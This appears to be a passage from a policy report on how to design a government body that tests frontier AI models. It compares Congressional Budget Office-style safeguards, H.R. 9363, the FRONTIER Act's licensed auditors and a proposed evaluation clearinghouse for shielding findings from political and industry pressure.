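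The public record shows only that the British institute and the EU's bodies are exposed to political influence. Ministers openly narrowed the British institute's subject matter. The European Commission could ignore its scientific panel's advice, but that is not evidence that it has. The UN panel depends on governments to appoint its members and provide its resources, and Britain could stop funding the International AI Safety Report.

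The lack of evidence that findings have been altered is less reassuring in the American case than in the others. When Foster's superiors withheld his Medicare estimate in 2003, Congress could eventually compare it with CBO's. An altered test result for an unreleased American model would be hard to detect if the result were classified and no other government had tested the model. The developer might notice, but would have little reason to object if the change made its product look safer. Joint work such as the assessment of Kimi K3 offers some protection, because British officials who do not answer to the White House have seen the same results.

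## Designing a body to assess advanced AI

CBO's safeguards protect it from pressure from politicians. A body that assesses AI needs the same protection, but it also depends on the companies whose models it tests, so copying CBO's rules would leave it open to pressure from those companies.

### Why budget safeguards weaken

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the effects of bills that anyone can read, mostly with data from government agencies. An AI company, by contrast, owns the model, its training records and the logs of how people use it. If the company withdraws from a voluntary agreement, the testers have nothing to test, so the company can reward or punish them much as a principal can. Economists can check at least part of a CBO estimate, but outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model.

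Depending on several companies gives a testing body less protection than answering to several opposed politicians. Rivals would complain if testers went easy on one company, which discourages favouritism. But a finding that the newest models are dangerous could hurt all the companies, so they would push the testers in the same direction, like the two parties with riverside towns in the flood example.

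Unlike the Congressional Budget Office, a body that assesses advanced AI must keep some details from attackers, which makes its work harder to publish. A politician who dislikes a finding can then cite security as a legitimate reason to withhold it.

Results also go out of date quickly, because a company can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after the test. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced models, a new feature or the release of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) may call for a new risk assessment. An assessor therefore cannot spend 18 months on panels and outside review, as OTA did. It will also struggle to build a track record like CBO's, because if testers warn that a model is dangerous and the company fixes it, nobody learns whether the warning was right.

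Finally, few people can test a frontier model. CBO can hire economists from universities, but many qualified testers work for the models' developers. Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in private companies and that the government should recruit them for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. A tester who expects to return to industry in two years has a reason not to offend a future employer. A strict ban on hiring from the companies would remove that conflict, but it would also exclude many of the best candidates.

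### A finding one week before release

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that can break into a realistic copy of a power company's network in more than a quarter of attempts. A week before a release, testers find that the new model succeeds in 8 attempts out of 20. The company asks for a longer test. The request is reasonable, because a model whose true success rate was exactly 25 per cent would do at least this well in about one test in ten. But another 80 attempts would take five days, and the delay would also suit anyone who wants the release to go ahead.

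The next step depends on where the testers work. In this table, the department's unit is based on H.R. 9363, the House bill on the American centre, and the private auditor is based on the FRONTIER Act.

| Testers' employer | Who can demand access | Who can delay the finding | Who can publish it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House office | Nobody; the company must agree | The president and his aides | The president | The president, through departments with legal powers |
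| Department's unit | Nobody; the company must agree | The director and the secretary | The director, but company information only with consent | The secretary, if another law allows it |
| Congressional office | A committee, by subpoena | The company, by fighting the subpoena | The office, under its own rules | Congress, by passing a law |
| Independent agency | The agency, if its law says so | Members who block a vote | The agency | The agency or a secretary, depending on the law |
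| Licensed private auditor | The auditor | The auditor, within legal deadlines | The company, with redactions | The commerce secretary |

A White House office could show the president the result that afternoon. He could ask the company to wait, or have the Commerce Department restrict the model, as it restricted Anthropic's in June. He could also decide that the risk was worth taking and keep the finding secret. The decision may be defensible, but Congress would not know about it.

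H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would improve the position of a unit inside a department. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), prepared for the House science committee, would include the centre's director in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The finding could therefore reach the president's staff on the first day. The bill provides no similar route to Congress. The director could publish the evaluation but would not have to. Information the company supplied would stay secret unless the company consented to its release, and no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. The success rate is arguably the testers' own information, but the company's lawyers could dispute that, which might easily take a week.

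A congressional office that followed the Congressional Budget Office's practice would share a finding with both parties at about the same time, but it would have more trouble getting the finding. A committee could subpoena the company's records, but the company could contest the subpoena until after the release. Even if the company cooperated fully, the office could only warn people, because under *Bowsher v. Synar* Congress could not give it the power to block a release, and Congress itself would be unlikely to pass a law in time.

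Congress could give an independent agency the right to inspect models, a duty to publish and the power to stop a release. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the agency's leaders would probably lose their protection from removal by the president if it had that last power. A commission would also have to meet within the week. If its law required four of its five members to be present, two who favoured the release could prevent a vote by staying away.

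The FRONTIER Act would give the auditor the best access. This part of the Act would cover developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to retain a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, and show it unredacted records and systems. A developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the government could also ask a court to order access. The maximum fine is less than a quarter of the average daily revenue of the smallest company covered.

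The auditor would then have to judge how urgent the finding was. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is, roughly, a present or impending danger of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An auditor that thought the model posed such a risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the release for up to 45 days, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem.

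If the auditor thought the danger was less urgent but an earlier favourable report was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the company and the department. The company would have a week to reply to the auditor, and the auditor would then have another week to judge the reply. The department might not see that exchange until three weeks after the release.

The public might learn little. The bill requires the company to publish its auditor's regular reports, which come at least every six months, but not the supplemental ones. The company must also publish its own risk assessments, with redactions, when it releases a new model. State attorneys general who sign up would receive the supplemental reports and urgent referrals. Because these officials come from both parties, a secretary would find it hard to keep a warning entirely from political opponents.

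If the secretary issues an order, Congress must receive a copy and the reasons within three days, but the bill does not require anyone to tell Congress when the secretary receives an urgent referral and does nothing. A secretary who wanted to protect a company by ignoring a referral would therefore leave less evidence than one who wanted to punish it with an order.

### A law for the existing centre

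Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). No later action is known, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

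Transformer argues that a founding law would help insulate the centre from politics and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. But the bill would do less to protect the centre's ability to report candidly. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no protection from removal, so another director could last only four days. Publication would be optional, so officials could also pause the centre's reports again. The law would expire after five years, which would force Congress to review the centre's work. But the centre would need defenders each time the law came up for renewal, and OTA lacked them in 1995.

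The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, twice its current appropriation, and limit it to 15 experts on special pay. Obernolte proposed $100 million and no cap on experts, then withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. According to Transformer, a House rule capping the amount a bill could authorise for an agency was also an obstacle. Whichever sum the bill authorised, Congress would still have to provide the money in its spending laws.

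Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department because Commerce's mission to promote growth can conflict with testing for danger. H.R. 9363 would allow but not require the secretary to study moving the centre, and only to another part of Commerce.

The Energy Department has the best case for housing the testers, because it has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, knows more about military uses but also buys AI. Its quarrel with Anthropic over "any lawful purpose" shows the danger, since testers there would be assessing a company from which their own department wanted concessions. The State Department has diplomats but would have to build a testing staff. Moving the testers to any of these departments would give them new colleagues but leave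 them under a secretary who serves the same president.

### Auditors with a government licence

The auditors first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Representative Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and limited state AI laws more than most Democrats would accept. Its sponsors had not introduced the full draft by July and began introducing parts of it separately. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the part on auditors on 23 July.

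Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it licenses auditors to judge each company's safety plan instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, adds that competing auditors would improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any auditor whose work failed.

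But auditors may also compete to be lenient. Suppose five companies are large enough to need an auditor and three auditors share the work. Losing one client could cost an auditor half its income or more. The bill does not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one, although the regulations could.

The bill has some protections against this. The auditor must send each regular report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company can't see the final report first and ask for changes. The department must revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives auditors a reason to report bad news. The department can also order an extra assessment to check an auditor's work.

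However, the secretary of commerce would appoint a new under secretary, who would write the detailed rules on auditors' independence. An administration friendly to the companies could write weak rules. For a separate annual audit of whether large developers follow their own safety plans, the bill itself bans financial ties between company and auditor, as well as payment that depends on the result. Extending those bans to the licensed auditors would leave less for the under secretary to decide.

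The bill would also have a private auditor make the kind of value judgement that CBO leaves to Congress. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A tester can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but whether cheaper software is worth a small chance of mass death is a value judgement. Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

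The industry group NetChoice warned that audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which discusses the earlier draft. J. B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the measures would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. His objection is more serious, because the bill allows confidentiality rules and redactions to protect trade secrets but cannot supply the department with staff who can judge the quality of an audit.

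LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won both chambers that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This affects who can check the auditors, because the version introduced in July would stop states from imposing their own audits.

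The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). The article mentions $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. FedScoop gave the same figure for the Great American AI Act, so parts of that larger draft may still be under consideration.

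### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to companies. Because companies could neither hire nor dismiss their auditors, the auditors would have little to gain from pleasing them.

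Garcia and Siegel Singh argue mainly by analogy with crash tests, drug approval and the auditing of company accounts. Better evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Some factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. The assigned auditors were much less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

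The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show the effect of the assignment alone. Chimney smoke is also easier to recheck than the dangers of an AI model. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report.

Because the fees would be optional, a company that expected a harsh audit might stay out unless joining brought some benefit, such as easier government contracts. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that *Slaughter* makes independent agencies more partisan, so Congress should use federal agencies to oversee private auditors instead. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body with power over private firms, and a president who controlled it could assign lenient auditors to favoured companies. Choosing at random among qualified auditors would make that harder. In September 2026 the clearinghouse was a think tank's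 proposal, not a bill.

### A congressional office and a new agency

Neither H.R. 9363 nor the FRONTIER Act would create a technology office in Congress. House members from both parties have launched a more modest effort, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system fails, caucus members will ask their contacts in industry and government what happened and advise Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. This approach is quick and cheap, but members will rely on people they may need to investigate. Congress was in much the same position with its space and weapons programmes before it created OTA.

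The FRONTIER Act assigns GAO an annual report on whether the auditors are independent of the industry. This task suits a congressional body better than testing a model in the week before its release. GAO would have months to work, would not have to publish dangerous details, and would report to committees with members from both parties. A revived OTA could assess the tests themselves, for example by studying whether a model's behavior in a simulated network predicts its behavior in a real one.

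Some Democrats and their allies want a much more powerful body. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was staffed and had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both bills went to committee. The department's secretary would presumably serve at the president's pleasure, like other cabinet members. The department would have far more power over companies than the present centre, but no more independence from the White House. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency, which would face the legal problem that *Slaughter* created.

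### The choices and what supports them

The evidence for the main design choices comes from outside AI assessment.

| Choice | What it should prevent | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the head | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | A poor head is harder to replace | Mostly analogy with CBO |
| Appointment by both parties | A partisan head | Deadlock and empty seats | Mixed evidence from OTA and state forecasts |
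| Money for several years | Threats to the budget | Congress has less control over a failing body | Analogy; OTA's closure shows the danger but does not test the remedy |
| Publication deadline with a security exception | Quiet suppression | Rushed or overcautious reports | Analogy with CBO and the 2003 Medicare affair |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Favours to past or future employers | Fewer qualified testers | Analogy; the Gujarat experiment supports changing how auditors are chosen and paid |
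| Second evaluator | Undetected mistakes or altered results | More staff and more access to secrets | Discouraging evidence on forecasts; analogy for AI |
| Assessment separate from the decision to restrict | Findings that justify a decision already made | Slower action | Constitutional rulings and analogy with CBO |

The length of a fixed term is harder to choose for AI than for budgets. A director who knows the field well in 2027 may be out of date by 2031, but with a shorter term the director would face reappointment, and the pressure that comes with it, sooner. A non-renewable term of about three years would avoid much of both problems. The director would still need another job afterwards, so a temporary ban on working for AI companies would have to come with enough pay to make the post attractive.

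Bipartisan appointment works best when the parties want different findings, and on AI they often don't. The science committee was unanimous, and the sharpest disagreements have been inside the administration and among Democrats who differ over a pause. The members of a board evenly split between the parties might therefore share a blind spot. Adding some members who know the industry and others who distrust it could bring more disagreement, but the board would also take longer to agree.

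Funding the body for several years at a time weakens the threat of an annual cut. Industry fees do the same only if the law makes them compulsory and sets the amount, because voluntary fees give companies the power over the budget that Congress has given up.

A publication deadline needs a narrow exception. Congress could require the assessor to announce within two weeks which model it had tested, for what danger, and whether the model exceeded the threshold. The method could stay secret, but the leaders of the relevant committees from both parties would see it. The secrecy would end after six months unless an official renewed it in writing. In the example of the power company's network, attackers would learn from the announcement that the model was worth trying. That risk is real, but it would be smaller if the developer delayed the model's release until it had repaired the safeguards.

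A second evaluator is more valuable if it works differently from the first. If two teams each miss a dangerous ability one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in 25. If they use the same tests on the same version of the model, both may miss it almost one time in five. Competition between OMB and CBO did not make forecasts more accurate, perhaps partly because the two shared so much information. For AI, a second team may be more useful as a check on officials than as a way to catch missed abilities. An official who altered one team's result would risk being contradicted by the other, particularly if it worked for another government.

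The FRONTIER Act would separate assessment from the decision to restrict a model, since the auditor reports and the secretary decides. The government, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the secretary's emergency orders. If the Anthropic controls in June had fallen under this rule, Congress would have received the reasons for them and any technical assessment the department had prepared. But the separation is incomplete, because the secretary would also head the department that licenses the auditors and promotes the industry.

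Separation also risks producing warnings that nobody has to answer, which was part of OTA's problem. One remedy is to require the secretary to respond publicly to each finding before the planned release date, but leave the decision with the secretary. This would be safer than making a bad finding delay a release automatically, which might turn the assessor into an executive official. In *Bowsher*, the Court struck down a scheme that gave the head of GAO such a role by letting his report bind the president to make particular spending cuts.
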